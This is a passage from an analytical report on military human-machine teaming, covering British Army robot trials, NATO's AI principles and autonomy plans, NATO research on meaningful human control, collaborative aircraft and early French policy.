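The ministry has made the most progress on open architectures, the common technical standards that the 2018 note called for so that machines from different makers could work together. In Estonia, the Army connected products from about a dozen companies in four months, using an open message format between some of them. It would have struggled to do that with the closed systems it usually buys. But the work is far from finished. By ARX's account, no ground robot joined ASGARD until the 2026 exercise in Kenya, about 18 months after the first trial. The ministry has given its new centre for uncrewed systems the job of establishing common standards and open architectures, eight years after the note.

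The Army's ASGARD lets people share targets, whereas the note describes a pool of machines they can borrow. One platoon's robot can find a vehicle for a headquarters to attack, but in the published accounts nobody takes over somebody else's robot. Sharing targets may well be the better idea, because passing on a position takes a short message, while passing on control of a moving machine requires a second operator who knows how it works and what it was doing. However, the note's answer to an overloaded operator, handing a machine to a colleague, remains largely untested.

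Collective training has started on a small scale. The same brigade took part in Estonia and in both Kenya exercises, which should help it build experience, but different battalions used the robots in Kenya in 2025 and 2026. The plan for 2026 also includes money to use 2,700 square kilometres of the Army's training area in Canada for uncrewed systems. The Army met its first target, a light brigade with its own robots and drones by 2025, only as an experiment, with a prototype network and a handful of machines. In September 2025 the ministry said it still needed to develop the skills for human-machine teaming and the legal and policy frameworks to support it.

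The 2018 note also called for repeated experiments, which the Army has held. In 2022 the Army promised to judge its progress by "quantifiable operational advantage". The official claims about ASGARD include no such figures, and the one precise number from Kenya came from the manufacturer. British trials so far suggest that robots can spare soldiers some dangerous work. They do not show whether human-machine teams fight better than well-equipped soldiers without robots, because the Army has not published a trial that compares the two.

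## NATO's artificial intelligence and autonomy strategies

NATO has few forces of its own to experiment with, because its member states own and train nearly all the forces that would fight in a war. Its strategies on AI and autonomy are therefore agreements between governments about how each will behave. They draw heavily on US policy, borrowing the Pentagon's code of ethics for AI but not the Third Offset strategy. They hardly mention human-machine teaming and set no minimum level of human control over weapons.

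That judgement rests on summaries, which are all NATO has published of its two AI strategies, its autonomy plan and the decision that created its AI review board. The full texts may contain firmer promises about human control, but it would be strange for NATO to keep them secret when one of its stated aims is to win public trust.

### Six principles, five of them American

NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). They wanted to set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster, protect their own systems from interference, and guard against hostile uses of AI. The strategy centres on six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every type of AI application that allies develop or consider deploying. NATO called the principles a "baseline" and said they do not supersede any national or international commitment.

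The Pentagon had adopted five principles of its own in February 2020. The full wording is in JAIC's *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that coordinated their use. The Pentagon wanted its approach to spread. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, described how the office built its work, including its work with allies, around the phrase "responsible AI", which NATO also uses. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) judged that NATO's six principles strongly reflect the American five. A line-by-line comparison supports this:

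| NATO principle | What allies promised | Change from the American version |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | To keep AI within national and international law, including the law of armed conflict | New, as the Pentagon had no separate principle on law |
| Responsibility and accountability | To use judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Mostly copied, with accountability added |
| Explainability and traceability | To keep AI understandable and open to review | Explainability added, "auditable" dropped |
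| Reliability | To define each use and test the system for it throughout its life | Nearly word for word, but with "robustness" in place of "effectiveness" |
| Governability | To keep AI to its intended functions and be able to step in | Human-machine interaction added |
| Bias mitigation | To reduce unintended bias in AI and its data | The Pentagon called this principle "equitable" and did not mention data sets |

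Some of NATO's smaller changes to the Pentagon's wording matter for teaming. The Pentagon wrote that its personnel would exercise judgement and that the relevant staff would understand the technology. NATO promised AI that is "appropriately understandable" and "developed and used with appropriate levels of judgment and care", but did not specify who must understand it or exercise judgement. This is probably because 30 governments drafted the text together. The omission matters because a system can be understandable to its designers even if the officer using it does not know how it works.

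NATO also asked for tests of robustness where the Pentagon had asked for tests of effectiveness. The American text is closer to the idea of teaming on this point, because whether people and machines do better together than apart is a question about effectiveness.

### What governability requires

Governability is the only principle in which NATO mentions how people and machines work together. Under it, allies promise to develop and use AI according to its intended functions. They also promise that it will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and steps such as switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

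Software that searches satellite images for tanks illustrates the principle. An analyst can open the image behind each alert and overrule the software, which provides the human-machine interaction. If the software starts to flag combine harvesters in August, somebody has to notice the jump in alerts, trace it to the harvest, and be able to turn off alerts for farmland until engineers fix the fault. If the software sent its alerts straight to a gun battery and no analyst could see them, it would fail the principle on any sensible reading.

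In less extreme cases, the principle gives little guidance because NATO did not explain what makes interaction appropriate. An analyst who checks every alert and one who checks a sample of 20 each week are both interacting with the software.

NATO added the phrase about interaction to the American text, possibly taking it from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats already used it. In principle the addition is an improvement, because an off switch helps only once something has gone wrong, whereas interaction covers ordinary operation, when a team does most of its work.

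NATO loosened the Pentagon's requirement for shutting systems down. The Pentagon requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, whereas NATO requires the ability to "take steps", such as disengagement or deactivation. The difference could matter for a loitering munition that operators cannot recall after launch, which is hard to reconcile with the American wording. Under NATO's wording, an ally could argue that a timer that disarms the warhead after 40 minutes qualifies as such a step, although the timer would not prevent a mistake before then.

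### The Autonomy Implementation Plan

In October 2022, NATO defence ministers endorsed a plan for autonomous systems. One intended outcome was for allies to have "a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems", which suggests that they did not yet have one. Britain, for example, had only just abandoned a definition under which almost nothing counted as autonomous.

Allies also want to deploy "systems of systems" together and to manage "different levels of autonomy". A system of systems is a group of machines that are each useful alone but can do something together that none could do separately. Suppose several allies are hunting a submarine in the Baltic. One sends an uncrewed boat that listens with sonar, another sends a drone that drops listening buoys, and a program ashore combines the data from both. The boat steers itself and the program ranks possible contacts on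 its own, but a person approves each drop because the drone carries only a few buoys. Managing levels of autonomy means both choosing these settings and knowing what they are at any moment.

NATO's approach resembles the British idea of variable autonomy, but the British concept note covers in much more detail who would change the settings and why. NATO's summary doesn't specify who would manage them. In 2003, officers in a single army lost track of which mode a Patriot battery was in, and that mistake would be easier to make with machines from several countries.

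The plan's summary never mentions human-machine teaming, even though the idea was well established in American and British policy by then. A system of systems connects machines to other machines, and the plan mostly mentions people as those who need to trust the machines. NATO did write of building "appropriate levels of trust", which allows that a machine may deserve less trust. It also warned that rivals may use disinformation to create public distrust of military autonomy, though people can also have good reasons for distrust.

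NATO said it would align with the 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that states endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they discuss these weapons. The summary spells out only two of them: that the law of armed conflict applies fully to all weapons, and that the convention is an appropriate framework for the subject.

The two UN principles that NATO highlighted have the least to do with teaming. Others state that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that human-machine interaction should ensure that weapons comply with the law. By aligning with the whole set, NATO is politically committed to these as well. It is odd that NATO did not highlight them, since they would have provided the missing link between governability and weapons. However, the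 UN principles don't set a threshold for human-machine interaction either, and they allow it to take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life.

### The Data and AI Review Board

NATO made a new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board responsible for putting the six principles into practice. Ministers agreed to establish the board in the same month as the autonomy plan. Each country nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

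According to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), the board writes toolkits, gives guidance and hosts discussions. None of its published functions lets it approve or reject a weapon. NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies must periodically assess their AI projects against the principles and comply with the board's certification standard once it exists. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools.

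The compulsory part applies where there are fewest weapons. In early 2023 NATO was piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis (NATO, 2023). Only imagery analysis is close to targeting, and the armed drones and missiles belong to states for which the tools are optional. The ministers also told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That is reasonable, since the board could easily overburden small projects with paperwork, but they did not also warn it against approving projects too easily.

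The board's first task was the certification standard. It is a process standard, so a certificate would show that developers had followed the right steps, but not that a system keeps people in control to a particular degree. The board began work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation from NATO headquarters (Nguyen, 2024), still described standards and toolkits as work for the board to do. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the standard but not its completion. No finished version had appeared publicly by early December 2026.

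The Pentagon moved faster than NATO, publishing its own Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. About a year later, Breaking Defense reported that officials had published or were preparing versions for various users, including foreign allies. Some allies may therefore apply NATO's principles using American tools.

The most practical related document that NATO has made public is its Data Quality Framework of August 2025, although NATO (2025) did not credit it to the board. The framework follows the six principles and gives allies a common way to measure data quality, including whether data is accurate, complete and up to date. Outdated information allegedly led to the American strike on a school in the war with Iran. A rule requiring someone to check the age of a target record might have done more to prevent that strike than adding another person to approve it.

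### The 2024 revision and the problem of accountability

At the Washington summit in July 2024, NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy, mainly in response to generative AI. NATO called it "vital" to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. Breaking Defense described the strategy's summary as relatively optimistic about the technologies, despite its longer warning about disinformation.

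The revision left the six principles unchanged, although the reliability principle fits general-purpose models poorly. It requires "explicit, well-defined use cases", and allies are supposed to test a system within those. A program that recognises tanks has one use, whereas a general-purpose model can both summarise reports and draft an attack plan, and that flexibility is much of its appeal. An ally can comply by approving a model only for summaries, but it then has to stop staff officers from using the model to draft attack plans.

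NATO made a firmer commitment to testing when it revised its strategy in 2024. In 2021 it had written that national test centres "could" support its ambitions, but the revision said it "will" use those linked to DIANA, its agency for working with start-ups, which by then had 182 test centres in 28 countries. These centres are supposed to be able to tell whether an application can be used safely and in line with NATO's principles. However, engineers cannot test whether human-machine interaction is appropriate until somebody tells them what to measure. NATO's scientists have studied that problem separately.

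The 2024 summary also contains the only direct reference to teaming in these public strategies. It lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that "merit NATO's attention", alongside the energy use of AI and the difficulty of adapting civilian products.

In 2021, NATO allies promised that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". In 2024, they acknowledged that accountability in human-machine teams still needed work.

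Suppose that software ranks 200 possible targets overnight, and a captain has until dawn to review them. The captain approves a target listed as a fuel depot, but it is actually a dairy. The captain can be held responsible for the approval, but a colonel set the deadline, a company trained the software, and an official certified it for this use. If the captain had two minutes per target and no access to the original images, blaming the captain alone would formally satisfy NATO's 2021 principle on responsibility without addressing the cause of the error. NATO did not say how to share responsibility in such a case, and it has not published an answer since.

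### Why there is no threshold

NATO decides by consensus, so any of its 32 members could have blocked a text it disliked. The United States favours appropriate levels of human judgment, while Britain asks for context-appropriate human involvement. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* notes that France's national strategy calls for "sufficient" human control. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) examines how European governments that favour meaningful human control apply it differently. All of these governments could accept "appropriate human-machine interaction" without changing their national rules.

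A specific threshold for human control would have required some allies to change their weapons or how they use them. Requiring a person to approve every target would have ruled out the automatic air-defence modes that many allies already rely on, and even the weaker requirement that a person be able to stop any weapon after launch would have excluded some munitions. A threshold would also have settled within NATO a dispute that the same governments were still having at the United Nations, where, according to *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence*, states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons or on the level of human control.

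Read charitably, NATO's six AI principles set a common minimum standard. Only some allies had national principles in 2021, so for the rest these may have been the first commitments of this kind. A small country that buys AI from a large foreign company can cite them when it asks for test results or an off switch, and its position is stronger if 31 other customers have made the same commitments. *NATO and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book chapter, discusses NATO's role in facilitating consensus and common approaches among its members, and the principles succeeded by that measure.

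A less charitable reading is that the allies settled for general wording because they could not agree on weapons. The public summary of the 2021 strategy does not mention weapons, and the closest the 2024 summary comes is a reference to the "weaponization of gendered narratives". Britain's standard is also vague, but it applies specifically to weapons. NATO's standard for human-machine interaction is the same for a missile as for a program that schedules lorry repairs, and the public texts do not require allies to show each other that they have complied.

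It is fairer to accuse NATO of evading the subject of weapons than of failing to adopt one threshold for everything, since a city street and a ship under missile attack call for different rules. NATO had other ways to address weapons. CEPA's *NATO Must Embrace AI and Autonomous Weapons*, for instance, calls for a united effort to standardise and regulate technologies that keep a human on the loop, which would be a narrower and more achievable task than setting a general threshold. NATO could also have asked each ally to tell the others what human role it requires for each class of weapon. Allies would not have had to accept a common rule, and units that have to fight together would know what to expect of one another. The six principles are a decent minimum standard for AI in headquarters but a very weak one for AI in weapons.

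### Faster adoption since 2025

Since then NATO has concentrated on adopting technology faster. At the Hague summit in June 2025, leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which sets a general limit of 24 months from identifying a need to getting a new product into the armed forces (NATO, 2025). Market research should take about three months, and testing and integration about 12 months once an ally has found a candidate product. If the stages follow one another, that leaves nine months for everything else, including the contract.

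A year may be long enough to test a drone, but it is short for testing a team, because the crew has to learn the machine, use it long enough to become bored or overconfident, and then face a failure. Hawley's work on Patriot suggests that problems start at this last stage. The plan's training courses are for procurement staff, defence planners and decision-makers rather than crews. This omission is understandable because training crews is mostly a national responsibility, but setting a deadline for buying machines without a matching goal for crews encourages allies to leave training to be finished later.

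Allies also agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks", mainly the risk that a purchase fails or that officials skip a customary step. These differ from risks to civilians, but some customary steps, such as repeated trials with ordinary operators, exist to protect people. The Principles of Responsible Use appear once in the plan, in a sentence saying that allies will follow them. NATO also announced Innovation Badges for products that have passed tests of maturity and readiness. A badge would be a good place to record how well people can supervise and stop a system, but NATO did not include that among its purposes.

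NATO followed this at the Ankara summit in July 2026 with an Innovation Scale-Up Package to help newer suppliers produce in quantity. It asked private investors for more money, set up a network to match companies with spare factory capacity, and published a list of what allies need most (NATO, 2026). The list includes air and missile defence, where people have the least time to decide, and deep strike, where they are furthest from the target. The package does not mention the six principles or human control.

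NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, in which leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models", does not mention the principles either. The declaration is short, so the omission may mean little, and NATO still presents the 2021 and 2024 strategies as current. But the texts that come with deadlines and funding are about acquiring machines quickly, and the principles have neither.

Under Drone Edge, another initiative from Ankara, allies plan to invest over $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and to have five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. NATO rarely sets numerical targets for the people in human-machine teams, and drone operators are the main exception. It did not set a target for the number of drones, so it is impossible to tell whether each operator will have to handle more of them than today.

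## NATO's research on human-autonomy teaming and human control

NATO's strategies call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" without defining it. Researchers in NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) have worked on that problem for about a decade. The STO is mainly a forum for member states to do joint research with their own staff and money, and its reports are advisory. Most of its work on teaming comes from the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel, whose reports and symposia have names such as HFM-247. The researchers usually write "human-autonomy teaming", which means much the same as human-machine teaming.

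NATO researchers have described well what a person needs to control a machine, but they have much less evidence that people and machines fight better together.

### From supervision to collaboration

HFM-247 was a working group on what its members called dynamically adjustable collaboration between people and machines. The usual arrangement is supervisory control, with a person on the loop. It relies on people to monitor the machine, which they do badly, and often gives them little information when they check on it. If a planning program shows a drone operator a new route without a reason, the operator can either accept it unchecked, which is risky, or work the route out again, which makes the program pointless.

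NASA, which took part in the group, described its approach in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a technical update for the other members. It wanted automation to behave more like a teammate by communicating in terms of goals and showing the reasoning behind its recommendations. Operators would still supervise the automation, but they could better judge when to trust it and concentrate on the functions that needed watching.

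Collaboration is adjustable if the division of work can change during a task, and engineers have two main ways to arrange this. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to hand work over and when to take it back, while in adaptive automation the software decides, for example when it detects that the operator has fallen behind. Delegating takes time, and operators usually have the least time when help would be most useful. Software that takes over avoids this delay, but the operator may lose track of who is doing what. That kind of confusion contributed to Patriot's shootdown of an American F-18 in 2003.

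A working agreement can reduce both problems. Before the mission, the operator decides which changes the software may make alone. For example, a drone might fly around a storm without asking, ask before it leaves its assigned area, and never arm its weapon without an order. The software can then take on more work at busy moments, but only within limits the operator already knows.

Another method is the play, a named routine such as "inspect this building". The operator calls the play, the software proposes vehicles and routes for it, and the operator accepts the proposal, changes part of it or does the job by hand. With both methods, work passes between person and machine, but the person keeps the authority to assign it.

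### An emergency diversion, step by step

NASA's demonstrator, described in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, was a civilian ground station for airline dispatchers, who follow flights and help crews when plans change. It included the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a program that recommends where to divert an aircraft in trouble. NASA built the station around two-way communication, transparency about the automation's reasoning, and an interface directed by the operator.

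Here is how that could work on an invented flight over the American Midwest, where a passenger has chest pains:

1. The dispatcher selects the flight and asks the planner for somewhere to land. The planner does not divert the aircraft by itself.
2. The planner ranks several airports and shows how each scores on factors such as weather, distance, runway and medical care.
3. The dispatcher sees that the first choice is the nearest airport, but that it scores poorly on medical care.
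4. The dispatcher tells the planner to give medical care more weight. The planner ranks the airports again, and a city 12 minutes farther away comes first.
5. The dispatcher checks the weather there and sends the recommendation to the crew.

If the planner had shown only its first choice, the dispatcher would have had no quick way to find the problem in step 3. Step 4 makes the exchange two-way because the dispatcher changes how the planner weighs its options instead of just rejecting its answer.

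The dispatcher can still tell the planner only a limited range of things. If the dispatcher has just heard that the hospital in the city is turning patients away, and the planner has no setting for that, the dispatcher has to overrule the planner. A general-purpose AI model could now accept this news as an ordinary sentence, but the dispatcher might find it harder to check how the model had used the sentence than to glance at a table of scores.

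NASA's participants rerouted aircraft with and without the teaming features. They preferred the station with the features and reported that it reduced their workload. The results are encouraging for a prototype, but people can prefer a tool that does not improve their decisions. Diverting an aircraft is also an easier test than combat, because the dispatcher, crew and passengers all want the same outcome and no adversary is feeding the planner false weather reports.

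### What experiments have measured

In 2018 the STO held HFM-300, a symposium on human-autonomy teaming. Its technical evaluation opens with a quotation from the British concept note, published only months earlier. The field was still young and had no agreed ways to measure how well a team performed.

In 2024, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) held another symposium, HFM-377, on human control in information warfare. In its summary of the event, the STO still called for robust measures of meaningful human control and more research on how people and AI interact. Without such measures, two laboratories can both report that people stayed in control but mean different things by it. The STO also warned that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)". In 2025, NATO's leaders endorsed a 24-month limit for adopting new products.

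IMPACT, an American military research project, developed software that lets a single operator direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles by calling plays. In a 2016 article, Joseph Mercado and colleagues reported a test in which 30 people used a simulated version of such a system. For each mission, a software agent recommended two plans and ranked one above the other. The higher-ranked plan was sometimes the wrong one, so the participants had to decide when to overrule the agent.

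Mercado and colleagues varied how much information the agent showed participants. The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The next level added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added its predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more as it showed more information. Their workload and response times did not increase.

This supports NASA's case for transparency, mainly because people made better choices as well as trusting the system more. If only trust had risen, the display would just have made people more compliant. But the test was a simulation with a small sample, and a real operator may have far less time to read the display.

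Laboratory researchers have compared mixed human-machine teams with all-human teams, a comparison that British trials lack. In a 2018 article, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers reported on 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had a pilot, a navigator and a photographer. The pilot was a software agent in ten teams, an inexperienced person in another ten, and an experienced experimenter in the remaining ten.

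The teams with a software pilot did as well on the overall mission as those with a novice, but processed targets less efficiently. The teams with an experienced pilot beat the novice teams on every measure and the software teams on nearly all of them. Whether an army would benefit from mixed teams therefore depends on which people the software replaces. A service short of trained pilots might accept software that matches a novice, but one with plenty of good pilots would lose performance by using it.

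The software pilot of 2018 was far less capable than today's models, so its score is weak evidence of what a machine could do now. The experiment's design is still useful, and the British Army could copy it by giving the same scouting task to three platoons, one with a robot, one with a novice patrol and one with an experienced patrol.

### What a person needs in order to have control

Some NATO researchers studied teams, and others asked what it means for a person to control an AI system. Michael Boardman and David McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, set out much of this work at HFM-377. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, distinguishes two motives for wanting control. Meaningful control is meant to meet legal and ethical obligations, and effective control is meant to make the system perform well.

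These motives correspond closely to the two claims in the centaur image, that a person should be in charge and that the human-machine team performs better. NATO's early description of human control combined them, defining control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that enable the best possible operational outcomes. Under that definition, an officer whose only informed choice was to stop a successful attack might not count as exercising control.

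A later NATO research group, HFM-330, improved on the earlier description of human control. Under its definition, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, whether that effect is immediate or in the future. This definition covers an officer who stops an attack.

The researchers also identified six dimensions of control. One of HFM-330's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel, a useful case because radio signals travel badly underground. The right-hand column applies the dimensions to a similar, invented mission.

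| What the person needs | What this could mean for a tunnel robot |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can hold fire, pull the robot back or send for soldiers, as well as approve a shot |
| Ability to affect the machine | The operator can stop it by radio, or has limited beforehand what it may do |
| Time | The operator can look, think and act before the robot does |
| Understanding of the situation | The operator knows that villagers sometimes shelter in the tunnel |
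| Understanding of the system | The operator knows that its heat camera cannot tell a rifle from a length of pipe |
| Ability to predict | The operator knows what the robot will do if it loses contact |

Each of these is a matter of degree. For example, if the robot's camera picks up a figure 30 metres away, walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second, they will meet in 20 seconds. If the video arrives two seconds late and the operator needs ten seconds to judge who it is, the operator has eight seconds left to act. Around the next bend, the rock blocks the signal and the operator has no time to act, however well they understand the robot and the tunnel.

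Adding the six dimensions into a single score can therefore mislead planners, because a high mark for understanding cannot make up for having no time or no means to intervene. The weakest dimension will often determine how much control there is. The researchers set no minimum for any of the six.

The dimensions help to expose what diplomats have started to call nominal human control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy but lacks the time, knowledge or means to change what happens. Boardman and McNeish link it to the "moral crumple zone", a term for someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The captain with 200 targets to review before dawn is in that position, and checking the captain's available time and understanding of the situation and the system would show the problem before anything went wrong.

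### Control before the mission

Operators must exercise most of their control over the robot in the tunnel before it loses contact. Boardman and McNeish call this prior control. British policy already allows it for defences that must react too fast for a person to supervise, and they add that it may be the only option when an enemy jams the link or there are more machines than people can watch.

Prior control is real control, but Boardman and McNeish argue that it is meaningful only if planners account in advance for the moral, legal and ethical situations the machine might meet. This is hard to do. The tunnel robot's planners might foresee a surrendering fighter and a wounded civilian but not a child carrying an empty ammunition box. The more varied the environment, the more situations planners must foresee, and the stronger the case for limits that don't depend on foreseeing them, such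 as forbidding the robot to fire once it is out of contact.

There is also some evidence that people feel less responsible for a decision when its consequences come later. In a 2021 article, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues described a simulation in which health professionals and a software agent sorted patients when there were too few resources for everyone. The agent's level of independence varied between versions. The professionals felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later.

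Participants also made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. This may be because they were short of time or trusted the agent too much. Either would be a problem for designers who hoped, based on Mercado's results, that showing the agent's reasoning would be enough. The study was exploratory and concerned medicine, so it is only a warning for the armed forces, but commanders who set a machine's limits and learn the results hours later face the same delay.

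### The bow-tie model and the life of a system

NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of HFM-330, classifies control by when people exercise it, whether one person or several do so, and whether it is direct or indirect. As GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* explains, the researchers treat control as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and technology, which needs attention for as long as the system exists. They reject the idea that it is a feature engineers can add to a machine.

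Their "holistic bowtie model" relates methods of control at different levels, from the people and machines doing a task to the organisation around them, society and even the Earth and space. An earlier paper, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), presented the model as a search for a dynamic balance between people and AI.

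The model is useful in practice because a method at one level can strengthen or cancel a method at another. For example, a designer might add a panel that shows the evidence against each proposed target, but the panel is useless if the unit's training doesn't cover it or if a headquarters demands an answer in ten seconds. An army that tested only the panel would conclude that the operators had control, and an inquiry after a bad strike might then blame the operators for not using the panel.

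The researchers list 17 possible methods, including design guidelines, measures of how well operators understand the situation, and training for organisations. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they stress that there is no universal solution and hope the methods will be a basis for further research. A project manager who can use only three of these methods would still have to work out which to choose. The model covers everything from control panels to outer space, which makes it a useful reminder of what to consider but gives little help in deciding what matters most.

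Boardman and McNeish draw on HFM-330's research to give more concrete guidance for each stage. They adapt a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues that covers the periods before, during and after a system's deployment and separates the work of governments, users and engineers.

Before a weapon is used, governments set the law and policy and review whether it is legal. The armed forces decide which functions to give to people and which to machines, train everyone involved and test the system with its users. Developers have to choose training data that suits the place where the system will operate. This is also when a buyer can ask for a stop button or a record of the system's decisions, since adding either later may be expensive.

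While an AI system is in use, human control depends on rules of engagement, the chain of command, legal advice and standard procedures. Units also need to monitor whether people follow those procedures and record who is responsible for the AI's effects. Such a record would help in the captain's case because it could name the colonel who set the deadline and the official who certified the software.

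After using a system, the forces should investigate incidents, review the system's behaviour and change the training. People also need a way to report failures and misuse, and a culture in which they are willing to do so. This stage is easy to neglect because it cannot undo a mistaken strike, but it is the only way to discover that operators have approved every recommendation for six months, or that the limits set beforehand left something out. Boardman and McNeish also want a new assessment whenever someone connects a system to others, since the combination can behave in ways that none of its parts did.

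This approach makes human control much harder to fake than a rule requiring a human in the loop does. It also spreads control across so many people that each may assume someone else is exercising it. The tunnel robot could still shoot someone it should not, even if a lawyer, a tester, a trainer and a commander had each done an adequate job. The remedy is to give one named person the authority to refuse to use the robot if any of the earlier work is missing.

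### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Some researchers object to calling people and machines a team. Members of a human team share a goal, can refuse an order and answer for what they do, whereas a robot has no stake in the result and no court can punish it. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack qualities that people need from teammates and that researchers should stop using the human team as the model. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, prefers to think of AI as a powerful tool, partly because this keeps responsibility with the people who build and use it.

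Calling a soldier and a machine a "team" could do harm in two ways. Soldiers who think of a machine as a comrade may trust it to notice when something feels wrong, as a person would. And after a mistake, an officer could say "the team failed" instead of explaining who approved the strike.

The researchers mainly reply that "team" describes how the work is organised, not the moral standing of those who do it. Boardman and McNeish use "human-machine teaming" to mean allocating functions between people and AI to meet objectives such as performance, safety and legality. This definition does not make the machine responsible, and all six of their dimensions of control belong to the human. The US National Academies similarly held, in a 2021 study of human-AI teaming, that people should be in charge of the team for both ethical and practical reasons.

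Team members do not have to be equals. A police officer and a sniffer dog divide a task, respond to each other and do better together than apart, but the dog is not held accountable for an unlawful search.

Other researchers defend the comparison because it is useful. An engineer who thinks of a robot only as a tool might make it accurate and sturdy but never consider whether it should warn its operator that it is about to lose contact. Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, review research on human teams for what might matter when a machine joins one, and give particular weight to social factors. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) applies teaming to human control, with patterns for dividing work between soldiers and robots and a case study of search and rescue.

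This reply successfully defends the research, but it does not address how the word "team" affects people who never read the definition. Researchers could measure that effect by giving two groups of soldiers the same unreliable software, calling it a teammate in one briefing and a tool in the other, and counting how often each group accepts its mistakes. Until someone has done this with military crews, armed forces lose nothing by using "team" when they design and train, and naming the responsible people when they write rules or investigate a strike.

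*Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), from NATO C2COE, the alliance's command and control centre in the Netherlands, keeps the stronger language of "true teaming". Drawing on a workshop, it lists cultural adaptation, knowledge of the systems, trust and training as requirements. These are almost entirely demands on people and their organisations, so a headquarters could meet them all while regarding its software as a tool.

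### Collaborative aircraft

The idea of a machine as a partner is most natural in the air, where pilots already fly with wingmen. Collaborative aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and might scout ahead, jam radars or carry extra missiles. In a paper on these aircraft, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited centre in Germany, traces the idea to the Third Offset. Robert Work's five building blocks for the Third Offset included crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together.

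Collaborative aircraft are also a hard test for the methods NATO's researchers recommend. A dispatcher at NASA's ground station could study a table of scores, but a fighter pilot with two uncrewed jets also has an aircraft to fly, and may have to evade a missile just as one of the jets needs a decision. Plays would help, because the pilot could order a jet to jam a radar without steering it there. It would also help to have a working agreement under which the jet may dodge a missile by itself but may not fire one.

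If an enemy then jams the radio link, the pilot's only control over the jet is through the terms already in the agreement. Planners on the ground will probably have set most of those terms before take-off, so they should also have to answer for what the jet does under them.

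## France: partly autonomous weapons under human command

France first took up teaming as a way to help fighter pilots. In March 2018 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, presented a study called Man-Machine Teaming. The DGA, France's procurement agency, used the study to pay the aircraft maker Dassault and the electronics company Thales to bring AI into combat aircraft. The idea was close to the American one. French thinking became more distinctive when officials moved from pilot assistance to weapons, because they first asked who would be responsible for an attack.

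### A study for the cockpit

According to Dassault Aviation's *Launch of the Man Machine Teaming advanced study programme* (2018), the study was due to take three years. Dassault led it and handled the combat air system, while Thales handled the sensors and the crew interface. The companies were to design future cockpits and autonomous systems, develop software that could learn and make some decisions, and improve sensors that learn.

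The result was supposed to be a "cognitive air system", in which the aircraft does more by itself. Thales promised in *Launch of the Man-Machine Teaming advanced study programme* that "the human element is constantly maintained in the decision loop". Taken literally, this would rule out an uncrewed jet that kept fighting after an enemy had jammed its link to the pilot, which French weapons policy has not done.

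About a hundred start-ups, small companies and laboratories were to contribute, and 19 projects had started by the end of 2018, according to Dassault Aviation's *Human-machine interface*. The aim was to put the best ideas into later versions of the Rafale fighter and into the New Generation Fighter, the crewed jet in the combat air system that France was planning with Germany and Spain.

There are few public results for the cockpit. OTH (2020), an online military journal, printed a concept image of a new-generation cockpit from the study, but neither company seems to have published a test of whether pilots would fly or fight better with it. *Human Machine Teaming and the Future of Air Operations* (2021), from the Paris think tank Ifri, does support the claim about performance, using the centaur to argue that people and machines can achieve more together than separately.

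### The minister's three principles

Parly (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, a speech at Saclay near Paris, opened with Garry Kasparov's 1997 chess defeat rather than the 2005 tournament that Robert Work preferred. Parly then recalled an American fighter instructor who lost a simulated air battle in 2016 to a program that could react 250 times faster than a person. These examples of machines beating people support spending on AI, for which Parly promised €100 million a year until 2025, but they give no reason to keep a person in command.

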